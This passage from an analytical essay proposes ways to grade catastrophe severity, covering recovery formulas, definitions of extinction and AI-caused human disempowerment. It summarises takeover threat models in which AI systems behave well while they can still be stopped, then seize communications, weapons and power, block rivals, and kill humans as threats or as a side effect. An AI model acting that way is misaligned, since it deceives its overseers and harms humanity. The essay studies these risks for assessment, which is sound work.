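She also considers objective chances, the kind President Kennedy had in mind when he put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The secret dictatorship is then easy to classify, because its chance of lasting is high whether or not anyone knows about it. Her reservation is that chances differ depending on whether one describes the world in terms of physics, psychology or politics, so someone has to choose a description. Under the evidential version, if everyone has known about a permanent takeover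 for ten years, today's probabilities already include it, and it no longer seems to subtract anything. A severity scale can avoid this problem by grading each event on evidence from just before it happened and recording the date of that evidence.

### A formula for incomplete permanence

A simple version of the expected-value approach is enough for most grading:

loss = direct loss + (1 − R) × F

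The direct loss is the death and suffering in the catastrophe and its aftermath. F is the expected value of the future before the catastrophe, and R is the probability that humanity recovers prospects about as good as those it had before. The formula holds only if a world that never recovers loses almost all of F. If a dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, R is 0.01 and the expected loss of future value is 99 per cent of F.

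For case 3, the direct loss is about 7.9 billion deaths, plus whatever the survivors endure. The last column below shows how many future lives would have to be at stake for their expected loss to outweigh those deaths, crudely assuming that a future life that never happens counts as much as a death today.

| Chance of recovery (R) | Share of the future lost | Future lives needed to outweigh the deaths |
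|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 790 billion |
| 0.9 | 10% | 79 billion |
| 0.5 | 50% | About 16 billion |

Case 3 carries a risk of unrecoverable collapse equal to 1 − R. If we rank catastrophes by how much of the future is lost instead of by deaths, extinction is 100 times as bad as case 3 when R is 0.99 and twice as bad when R is 0.5. Even with α at its lower value of 50 per cent, case 3 meets Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe only if the survivors are more likely than not to fail to recover.

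In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) objects that "unrecoverable" is a matter of degree and that a sharp category hides this. He suspects that even a setback like the 2008 financial crisis slightly raises the chance that humanity dies out early. Recording R answers most of this objection, since "existential" then only marks one end of a continuous quantity. Arepo is also right that writers use "recovery" for different things: regaining industry, regaining today's technology, or becoming able to settle space. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a recovered civilisation need not resemble ours. The formula should use the chance of regaining equally good prospects, which is harder than regaining industry.

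### Would the survivors rebuild?

Few people have studied whether a global catastrophe would be permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* describes Rodriguez as perhaps the person who has spent the most time on the question. She first asked whether a collapse would kill off the survivors within about a generation. She thought this exceedingly unlikely if 4 billion people survived the initial catastrophe, very unlikely with 800 million, and fairly unlikely with 800,000. Case 3 leaves 80 million survivors, which falls between the last two figures. She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

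Her optimism rests partly on leftover food and supplies, which would give survivors between a year and a decade to learn to feed themselves, and partly on how scattered the survivors would be. She supposes that 8 million survivors live in 80 groups of 100,000, and that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. Even then, the chance that at least one group survives is better than even. With the 80 million survivors of case 3 there would be 800 groups, and the chance of losing all of them falls to about 1 in 3,000. This calculation treats the groups' fates as independent. An AI system that was still attacking people everywhere, or an engineered disease that kept spreading, would break that assumption. The evidence on recovery comes from thinking about catastrophes that end, so it may be of little use for judging those in which AI systems remain active.

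Survivors of a catastrophe would still have to rebuild civilization. Rodriguez considered a case in which their descendants go back to hunting and gathering, in a draft from 2019 and 2020 that she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Farming arose independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly wherever the climate allows. Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once, and scholars disagree about whether the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China nearly industrialized or lacked something rare. Her best guess is that a society starting from scratch would take about 10,000 years to get from farming to industry, and her pessimistic figure is 90,000 years.

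But the survivors could learn from the books and ruins left behind. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 of them are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. Books there could last for centuries. Ruins alone might not teach survivors enough. People largely lost the Roman craft of building in concrete until the nineteenth century, even though the Pantheon was standing the whole time. Books teach practical skills badly, and small populations tend to lose skills because they have few pupils who surpass their teachers.

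A common worry is that survivors would lack fuel. In a passage quoted by Arepo, Bostrom suggested that they might be unable to recover if earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals. Rodriguez replies that a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850, and that charcoal could replace some coal. This is less reassuring if the collapse comes after another century of mining. According to Clover's review of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, counts the problem as one reason to stop burning fossil fuels. He is otherwise fairly optimistic. Arepo quotes his observation that most of the world industrialised within two centuries of Britain, which suggests to him that farming societies can generally industrialise once the knowledge exists. However, those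 countries could copy and trade with a working industrial economy, while survivors would have only the remains of one.

Allowing for these advantages, Rodriguez estimated that industry would return 3 to 90 times faster than it first arose. That means 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on her pessimistic one. She put the chance that humanity would recover before dying out from natural causes at 97 to 99.99 per cent, because the long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year.

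That range is too confident. Most of the speed-up comes from one factor that Rodriguez calls very speculative, a gain of 5 to 10 times from institutions and values that outlast the collapse. Without it, her other factors multiply to give a recovery between half as fast and nine times as fast as the original development. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* can rule out only natural extinction risks above about 1 in 14,000 a year, and at that rate her table gives chances of recovery as low as 32 per cent. That rate is an upper limit, so 32 per cent is a stress test rather than a best guess. The calculation also includes natural extinction as the only barrier to recovery, so it omits a second war and any trap that holds a society at a low level indefinitely.

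Rodriguez now thinks permanent stagnation is more likely than she once did, mainly because of extreme climate change. MacAskill, in a passage that Schliesser quotes in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), found it hard to see how even 7 to 10 degrees of warming could lead directly to collapse. Both could be right, because a rich civilisation might withstand heat that would stop people from restarting farming after a collapse, and temperatures might stay high for hundreds of thousands of years. An R of 0.99 therefore looks like the optimistic end of the range for case 3, and it is safer to publish the grade at several values of R than to pick one.

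### Repeated collapse and stagnation without collapse

Of the forms of permanent stagnation that Bostrom lists, only collapse without recovery fits the formula directly.

If civilisation can collapse and recover repeatedly, the chance of rebuilding once can be a poor guide to R. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources for one recovery, perhaps a few, but is much less sure about many. Suppose that every industrial civilisation has an even chance of getting through its dangerous period safely, and otherwise collapses. If survivors always have a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding, the first collapse reduces the expected future by 10 per cent, as the formula implies. But if the chance of rebuilding is 90 per cent the first time, 50 per cent the second and zero after that, because the easy fuel has gone, humanity's chance of eventually getting through is about 78 per cent before the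 first collapse and 56 per cent just after it. The collapse then reduces the expected future by 28 per cent, so R should be 0.72.

When progress levels off, there may be no disaster to recover from and no date on which the loss began, but an assessor can still ask how likely progress is to resume. Arepo argues that most of the loss comes from humanity staying on Earth and so dying out much sooner than it needed to, and that the lower quality of life in the meantime adds comparatively little. If F depends mainly on settling space, levelling off is therefore a slow form of early extinction.

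### Recovery with worse values

A civilisation could also regain its technology but use it worse than before. According to Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), MacAskill expects stagnation to weaken the economic case for critical thinking and scientific inquiry and to favour "hierarchy and conformity". Rodriguez is more hopeful because many institutions and customs have lasted far longer than the technology around them, though few readers would want to bring back some of the most durable ones.

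If the recovered civilisation's future is worth a share v of the original, the formula becomes

loss = direct loss + (1 − R × v) × F

With v at 0.9, the loss in case 3 is 10.9 per cent of the future when R is 0.99, 19 per cent when R is 0.9 and 55 per cent when R is 0.5. When values stayed the same, the loss at an R of 0.99 was only 1 per cent. Someone who is confident that the survivors would rebuild should therefore worry more about what kind of society they would build than about whether they would rebuild. The share v could also exceed 1 if people learned something from the disaster, but nobody has much evidence in either direction.

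### Do huge bounded harms become trivial?

Critics of longtermism think this reasoning minimizes enormous disasters. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes the survivable threats in MacAskill's book as "major bummers and bumps on the road". The formula does include the direct loss, but if F is large enough, 800 million deaths barely change the total.

The complaint is reasonable when a scale publishes only the total. On Rodriguez's pessimistic estimate, industry might take 33,000 years to return. Such a collapse would count as recoverable, even though more than a thousand generations would live and die without industry. A scale should therefore report the direct loss in its own column, counting the hardship of the recovery as well as the initial deaths, and a high R should never lower that grade.

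A loss can be as bad as extinction without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates more people this century than are expected ever to live after 2200, and tortures all of them. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as in extinction. Greaves accepts that one might exclude such cases by definition, because realistic losses of this size all involve lasting damage. Permanence is therefore a good practical test for the largest losses, but it does not justify ignoring the others.

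Even an assessor who cares only about the long-term future must take bounded harms seriously while their outcome is unknown. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that slow and indirect routes to an existential outcome may be more likely than a single event that kills everyone. They recommend that researchers study the weaknesses that let a shock spread, as well as the shock itself. In case 2, the pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, we assume that civilisation recovers, but people living through a real pandemic on that scale could not be sure it would. If they put R at 0.999, the expected loss would include a thousandth of the future, which outweighs the 800 million deaths if more than 800 billion people could otherwise have lived.

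## Deciding what counts as extinction

Writers use "extinction" for at least three outcomes: the death of every human, a fall to so few humans that the species cannot continue, and the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. In case 4, AI systems take control of the world against the will of humans and all humans die. This is certainly extinction in the first sense, but it may not be in the third, because the remaining AI systems could count as intelligent life.

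Some writers also use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, does so for the scenarios it covers, and this causes no problems within the review. But existential risk also includes collapse and dystopia, so a reader who treats an estimate of it from elsewhere as the chance that everyone dies may well overstate that chance.

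### How few survivors count as none?

Sienicki and Sienicki use the strictest definition, under which humanity is extinct only when no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. By this definition, a disaster that leaves a few hundred people alive but unable to have children is not yet extinction. Concluding that extinction will follow requires further assumptions about biology and the technology the survivors still have.

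Forecasters need a threshold that is easier to check than extinction itself, because nobody could confirm that every person had died. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. According to the institute's report on the AI questions, written with Rose Hadshar, participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The tournament had only one lower grade, for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Case 3, which kills 99 per cent of humanity, therefore gets the same grade as a pandemic that kills 11 per cent.

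Researchers disagree about whether 5,000 people could keep the species going. Rodriguez's estimates suggest that they probably couldn't. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If he is right, the tournament's threshold counts some recoverable disasters as extinction. The error is probably small, because most plausible events that would leave 4,000 people alive could also leave 6,000.

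A change of wording between surveys is a bigger problem. After the tournament, the institute asked participants about "human extinction" again, this time assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070, but it didn't define the term. The missing threshold could explain some of the difference between the two sets of answers.

A definition of extinction also has to settle what counts as a death. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI system turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring every brain to approve of the change. Scanning someone's brain and running it as software counts as death only if the person would object on reflection. Under this definition, humanity could be extinct while 8 billion human bodies were still alive, or could survive as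 software after every body had died. The definition is reasonable for asking whether people would lose everything that matters to them, but his figures would need adjusting before being used in a scale that counts bodies.

### How early is premature?

Greaves treats only *premature* extinction as a catastrophe, but she sets no date before which extinction is premature. The lack of a date hardly matters for AI, because on Rodriguez's main estimate of natural extinction risk, humans could otherwise expect to last hundreds of thousands of years. Any extinction in the next few centuries would therefore be premature by a wide margin.

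The time limit on a forecast matters more. Greenblatt counts only extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive powerful AI, looks ahead a few thousand years. Suppose AI systems take control in 2090 and the last human dies in 2150. This extinction falls within both periods, but a tournament forecaster who foresaw it would have had to answer that AI would not cause extinction by 2100.

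### If the AI systems survive, has the future been lost?

An asteroid that killed all humans would end the only technological civilisation on Earth. After an AI takeover, a technological civilisation might continue, and its value would then depend on what the AI systems are like and what they do.

Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life because he sees no reason to think the boundary of a biological species matches what we have reason to value. If our descendants evolved, or modified themselves, until they could no longer have children with people like us, a biologist might say that *Homo sapiens* had died out, but that need not be bad for anyone. Ord similarly extends "humanity" to any new moral agents we give rise to, because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral arguments.

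Both arguments are persuasive about descendants who change gradually. Ord's reason gives little support for extending them to machines that have killed their makers, because AI systems that responded to moral arguments probably wouldn't have killed everyone. Bostrom's wording does cover such machines if they count as intelligent life, but then AI could hardly cause extinction, since the AI systems would have to destroy themselves too. A survey that used this wording might get very low estimates of extinction risk from people who expect AI to kill every human.

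Greaves adds the condition that the intelligent life that continues must also be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. She adds it because, in her view, humans are special partly for their greater capacity for wellbeing than most other species, and partly for their intelligence, which has supported larger populations and higher living standards and might one day let them settle space. If intelligent, sentient AI systems replaced us, the replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She allows that the same could be true if the AI systems felt nothing themselves but created large numbers of other beings with good lives. An unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for our extinction, because its happiness would have existed anyway.

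If the AI systems are not conscious and create no conscious beings, the result is the wealthy future Bostrom describes, with no one to experience it. On views that value only wellbeing, such a future is worth nothing. Assessors have no agreed test for machine consciousness, so the grade has to allow for both possibilities.

Others think that replacing humanity would be a grave loss whatever follows. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would like humanity to build minds that surpass it one day. But they call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", and compare killing everyone who stands in the way of a grand future to a supervillain's behaviour. They also doubt that a superintelligence, an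 AI far more capable than any human, would necessarily be conscious.

The table shows how the definitions classify case 4, depending on what the AI systems turn out to be.

| Extinction means | Nobody is conscious | Unconscious AI systems create beings with good lives | AI systems are conscious and have good lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No living humans | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
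| No intelligent life from Earth | Not extinction | Not extinction | Not extinction |
| No intelligent, sentient life from Earth | Extinction | Not extinction, if those beings are intelligent | Not extinction |

A scale should use "human extinction" for the death of all humans, which people can agree on without settling what machines feel, and record the value of any successors separately. If s is the value of the successors' future as a share of the one that humanity would have had, the loss in case 4 is

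loss = direct loss + H + (1 − s) × F

where F is again the expected value of humanity's future. H is whatever an assessor thinks is lost when humanity ends, over and above the deaths and the lost wellbeing. Someone who shares the view of Yudkowsky and Soares might give H a large value, while someone who cares only about total wellbeing would set it at zero. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI systems are conscious, and in that event their future is half as good as ours would have been, s is 0.1 and the expected loss is 90 per cent of the future. It could exceed 100 per cent if the successors suffer. Even a very good successor future leaves the direct loss, some 8 billion killings, exactly where it was.

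### Takeover and extinction are separate events

Case 4 combines an AI takeover with human extinction, and either could happen without the other. In case 5, AI systems take over and everyone lives. Someone could also use AI to start a pandemic that kills everyone, without any AI system taking control. The probability of case 4 is the probability of a takeover multiplied by the probability that everyone dies if one happens, and people who agree about one of these probabilities may disagree about the other.

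The word "survival" doesn't reliably separate the two events. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count it as a failure to survive if AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives. Case 5 could therefore count as survival, depending on the details, in their estimate of "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, even though nobody disputes that it is a takeover.

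### Why a takeover might kill everyone

On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares argued that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". AI systems trying to get more of almost anything could use energy, materials and factories. If they expanded industry without limit, they would eventually take or ruin what people need to live, even if they didn't hate anyone. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die, probably in this way, if AI systems had all the power and no reason at all to keep humans alive. Some tournament forecasters added that AI systems might fight one another for resources and kill humans as collateral damage.

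The AI systems might also kill people to remove a threat. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Humans who had lost control to one AI system might sabotage it or build a competing one.

### Why it might spare some people

Greenblatt's main reply to the side-effect argument is that AI systems would need very few resources to keep humans alive. He estimates that doing so would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. Even a very slight reason to spare people could therefore be enough. The AI systems might not spare much else, since they could wreck the biosphere and keep people in a shelter.

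One possible reason is that the AI systems give human survival a little weight in their decisions. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a guide to this dispute, attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano the argument that AI could plausibly be somewhat nice to humans, as humans are somewhat nice to animals. Another possible reason is trade, since aliens the AI systems eventually met might reward them for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also takes seriously "acausal" trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

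Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first suggestion in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They grant that humans care slightly about many odd things, but doubt that AI systems would pick up preferences from every concept in their training data. They argue that caring about people "in the right way" is a narrow target. For instance, an AI system with a faint interest in humans might prefer to keep altered copies of them, which would not help the originals.

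In the discussion below *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader disputed that an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. The reader argued that a billionth of everything could still be a whole galaxy, and that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a tiny share however much it would buy, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Other participants suspected that such preferences are a quirk of human minds. Nobody knows how a future AI system's preferences would work, so the fact that sparing people would take few resources is weaker evidence that they would survive than it first appears.

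Greenblatt himself lists ways in which a slight motive could fail. The AI systems might be impatient, or locked in an industrial race in which any that slowed down would lose a lot. They might also never get round to acting on the motive. He notes that human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work.

He doubts that killing most people would usually help an AI system take over. Coups are often bloodless because killing provokes resistance, and an AI system that gained power gradually might face no serious threat by the end. Critics replied that coup leaders spare the population because they want subjects, which AI systems wouldn't need. This weakens the analogy, but killing would still provoke resistance, at least until the AI systems were secure, and by then they would have less to fear from humans.

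### An estimate of deaths given takeover

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent if AI systems take over. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 points of this, AI systems that actively want to kill people or remake them for about 4, and the takeover itself for about 5. In the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, he expects an average of 35 per cent of people to die. This adds about 26 points to the expected share of people killed, bringing it to about half of everyone alive.

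Greenblatt's estimate of half, which Greenblatt says is a guess, is an average over outcomes that include some in which almost nobody dies and some in which everybody does. A reply to Soares's post puts the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50 than to 99 per cent, but that is a probability of mass death, not an expected share of people killed.

Later in the same discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, to perhaps 35 per cent. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent, and said that much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. One participant thought that AI systems might well scan people without asking and that this needn't count as death, so some of the argument about how many would die was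 about what counts as death.

He also gave a 35 per cent chance that AI systems would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided that they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. His hopes for human survival therefore depend heavily on trades that nobody has observed, which is a good reason to treat 25 per cent as one informed guess.

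### From mass death to no survivors

Vermeer points out that an event that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. That is 160 times the tournament's threshold of 5,000. To get below the threshold, a catastrophe would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't show that it could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an extinction scenario must also explain why nobody manages to intervene, why people who depend little on modern infrastructure die as well, and why no remaining group adapts. Tournament forecasters who doubted extinction similarly argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of hunting them down.

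Vermeer's team at RAND examined how AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and found that it would be extremely difficult but not impossible. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. It would need the last ability because some people would survive the first disaster, and the AI would have to keep acting against them as the society that maintained its power supply and machinery collapsed.

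This argument is strong against sudden extinction but weaker against extinction that follows a secure takeover. Vermeer concludes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but those scenarios begin with an AI trying to kill people in a world that humans still run. If AI systems already ran the economy and kept expanding it, they could make the planet uninhabitable without trying to kill anyone, and remote communities would die along with the cities. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that humans who had lost control would probably never regain it, so the AI systems could take as long as they needed.

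An AI could kill billions of people to remove a threat, but that motive wouldn't explain killing the last few thousand, because scattered people without industry threaten nobody. Industrial expansion could kill them too, which is consistent with Greenblatt attributing more of the extinction risk to expansion than to removing threats.

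## Grading the permanent loss of human self-determination

In case 5, the comfortable takeover, humans never again decide anything important about their own future. This is permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, and of any realistic way to regain it.

An assessor needs separate evidence for the loss and for its permanence. A country under military occupation may have no say in its own affairs for five years and then recover it. Conversely, humans might still make most decisions on the day an AI system becomes impossible to remove. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use two quantities, the influence that humans have at a given time (from 0 to 1) and the probability that they keep it or get it back. They don't offer a way to measure the first, and they note that it doesn't specify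 how people share that influence. A world dictator is still a human with a great deal of influence, so case 6 belongs with the dystopias.

AI systems could also gain power without humans losing any. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, complains that writers on takeover have mostly tried to show that AI systems could seize power, and have neglected to show that this would disempower humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI, much as a town with a good flood wall can keep its streets dry without controlling the river. This may be harder with AI, because an AI system might look for a way around the safeguards.

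### Four tests

Four questions turn the definition into something an assessor can check:

1. Who makes the consequential decisions, such as those about war, law, investment and the design of new AI systems?
2. Can humans reverse a decision they dislike?
3. Can they replace the decision-maker?
4. Could they regain control if they tried?

Failing the first test alone means only that people have delegated something. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates and can't overrule it from month to month, but they could change the law at any time. The table applies the tests to AI systems.

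| Arrangement | Do humans decide? | Can they reverse decisions? | Can they replace the decision-maker? | Could they regain control? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system sets interest rates under a law that parliament can repeal | No | Not individual ones | Yes | Yes | Revocable delegation |
| An AI system runs the power grid, and the engineers who could run it by hand have retired | No | Some | In law only | After years of retraining | Recoverable loss |
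| AI systems run most of the economy, and the food supply would fail without them | No | Rarely | In law only | Only by risking collapse | Probably permanent |
| Case 5 | No | No | No | No | Permanent |

The fourth test matters most, and a legal right to switch off an AI system isn't enough to pass it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "irreversible entanglement", in which people can no longer remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and have lost the skills they would need to regain control. A government in that position could order a shutdown, but its citizens might starve as a result. The test should therefore be whether people could regain control without intolerable harm.

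Losing a skill doesn't always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's conversations with AI assistants, gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Its framework counts a lost skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. The study also looks at outcomes rather than capacities. If an assistant writes a public comment that doesn't reflect the user's values, the user has lost influence on that occasion, even if they could have written a better comment themselves. That approach is sensible for single conversations, but permanent disempowerment depends on what people can still do, so one bad outcome is weak evidence of it.

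The same framework shows a gap in the four tests. If AI systems have shaped what people believe and want, people might vote freely, reverse decisions and replace officials, yet always choose what the AI systems prefer. An assessor should count a decision as human only if people would stand by it after learning how the AI systems had influenced them. Without this condition, a sufficiently persuasive AI system would pass every test, though the condition is hard to check.

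In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their agency, and that the change might feel like a convenience. An assessor who waits for an obvious takeover could therefore wait too long. Companies test their backups by restoring files from them. A government could run a similar drill by operating a ministry or a power grid without its AI systems for a week, and a failure would be better evidence on the fourth test than any statute.

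### The sudden route

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes the two claims behind most accounts of a sudden AI takeover. The first is that a highly intelligent AI system could have almost any goal. The second is that systems with very different goals have similar reasons to keep themselves running and gather resources. In an example usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, takes over Earth's resources to build more computers.

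A takeover like this might begin when developers unknowingly train a very capable system to have goals they didn't intend. Its owners find it useful and give it access to money, computers and machinery. It behaves well while people can still stop it. Then it seizes what they would need to resist, such as communications, weapons and electricity, and prevents anyone from building a rival. The seizure makes humans fail the first three tests almost at once, and the block on rivals makes them fail the fourth.

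Each step could fail. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that capable AI systems need not seek power. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that the usual argument needs a system both extremely eager for power and extremely good at getting it. Bales also notes that people might avoid building such systems or might use other AI tools to resist them.

### The gradual route

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. People have explicit ways of influencing institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have an implicit one, which is that states and companies need them. A government that ruins its citizens loses its taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could remove that need in stages:

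1. AI systems do more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people. A firm that keeps its human workers and managers loses business to one that doesn't.
2. People earn a shrinking share of all income. They matter less as customers, and the state raises more of its taxes from AI companies and less from wages.
3. Machines replace soldiers and police. Rulers have fallen because their troops would not go on firing at crowds, as in Petrograd in 1917, and an autonomous weapon may have no such scruples.
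4. AI systems draft the laws and decide the court cases, until few people can follow the reasoning well enough to challenge it.
5. The organisations that profit from all this spend some of their money on getting rules that favour more automation. Meanwhile AI systems produce much of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want.

Each stage makes the others easier, and at no point does anyone have to choose the final result.

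Kulveit and colleagues compare the second stage with rentier states, whose governments rely on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison is useful but inconclusive. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found oil. But it also still needs its people as workers, soldiers and civil servants. No state has yet been able to do without its people in all of these roles at once, so we can't learn from history how such a state would behave.

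People who lose self-determination could still end up poor. In *relative* disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues use the term, people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems and their owners outbid them for land, energy and materials. Only relative disempowerment resembles case 5, and absolute disempowerment could end in extinction.

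Bales explains why highly capable AI systems might run things badly even if they did as they were told. Companies and governments would use them to serve narrow interests, and the systems might spend resources fighting one another. They would also tend to pursue whatever is easy to measure, so a system told to raise national income might favour heavily polluting industries that leave people no better off. Those who noticed might be unable to stop it, because the rich would be doing well, any group that gave up AI would fall behind its rivals, and people would have lost the skills to understand what was going wrong.

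### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit's team and Kasirzadeh for treating technology as the driving force and leaving people out. Jedlička says that every feedback loop in their scenarios makes the danger worse, and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue, organise and fight back. They also react to what they expect, much as customers who believe a bank is about to fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that begins because people expect very powerful AI, whether or not it has arrived.

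The criticism is fair about the overall shape of these scenarios but overstated in one respect, because Kasirzadeh does include resistance. In her account, citizens object to surveillance and governments respond with more surveillance. She also allows for partial recoveries along the way.

Strikes, mutinies and tax revolts have worked because rulers needed the people who took part. The gradual route removes that need, so opposition has its best chance early, before machines have taken over most of the work and the policing. A movement that forms after stage 3 may have nothing left to withhold that rulers still need. Jedlička's mechanisms make the outcome less likely and harder to predict, but no less severe if it happens.

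In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, some commenters suggested that people might keep their influence if each had an AI system that acted as a part of them, with no aims of its own, and represented them in markets and politics. Another commenter noted that Kulveit's team disagree, but couldn't tell why. They might doubt that everyone would get such a system, even if it were cheap to build, or they might think people would lose influence even if everyone had one. The first doubt is about how governments and companies distribute AI, which they could change. The second is harder to answer, because even a loyal representative may get very little if it has nothing to offer in return.

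### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's distinction is similar, but not identical, to the one between sudden and gradual routes. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She cites Ord, who thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

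She illustrates the second by imagining the world in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, small laboratories use AI to design more dangerous pathogens, and surveillance is almost everywhere. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock could end it.

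Her accumulative route ends in collapse, but the one Kulveit and colleagues describe can end with civilisation running smoothly and humans irrelevant to it. An assessor should therefore record the route and the endpoint separately. The severity grade depends on the endpoint, while the route affects how much warning people get and how likely they are to recover along the way.

Any test applied to one event at a time can miss a loss that happens slowly. Suppose that ten successive steps each remove a tenth of what remains of the expected value of humanity's future. Each step falls far short of the loss of half that Greaves would accept as the minimum for an existential catastrophe, but together they remove about 65 per cent. The solution is to grade the whole sequence as one event, using evidence from before the first step.

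A world that has drifted to stage 4 is also in more danger of a sudden takeover than today's world is. Bales argues that once AI systems run most of society, a group of them would need less skill to seize the rest and would risk less by trying. A weakened society would also be slower to notice a takeover attempt and to agree on a response.

### How much is left to humans?

People who discuss AI risk on internet forums often call the worst outcomes "doom", but they disagree about whether the word covers a comfortable but powerless humanity. *Levels of Doom*, a post on this disagreement, separates extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", a future that is very good for humans. It observes that many people today feel both powerless and fine, so a comfortable disempowerment doesn't strike them as a disaster. Yet they would have less power in case 5 than they have now. One voter has almost no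 influence today, but voters together can remove a government, whereas in case 5 even all of humanity acting together could change nothing.

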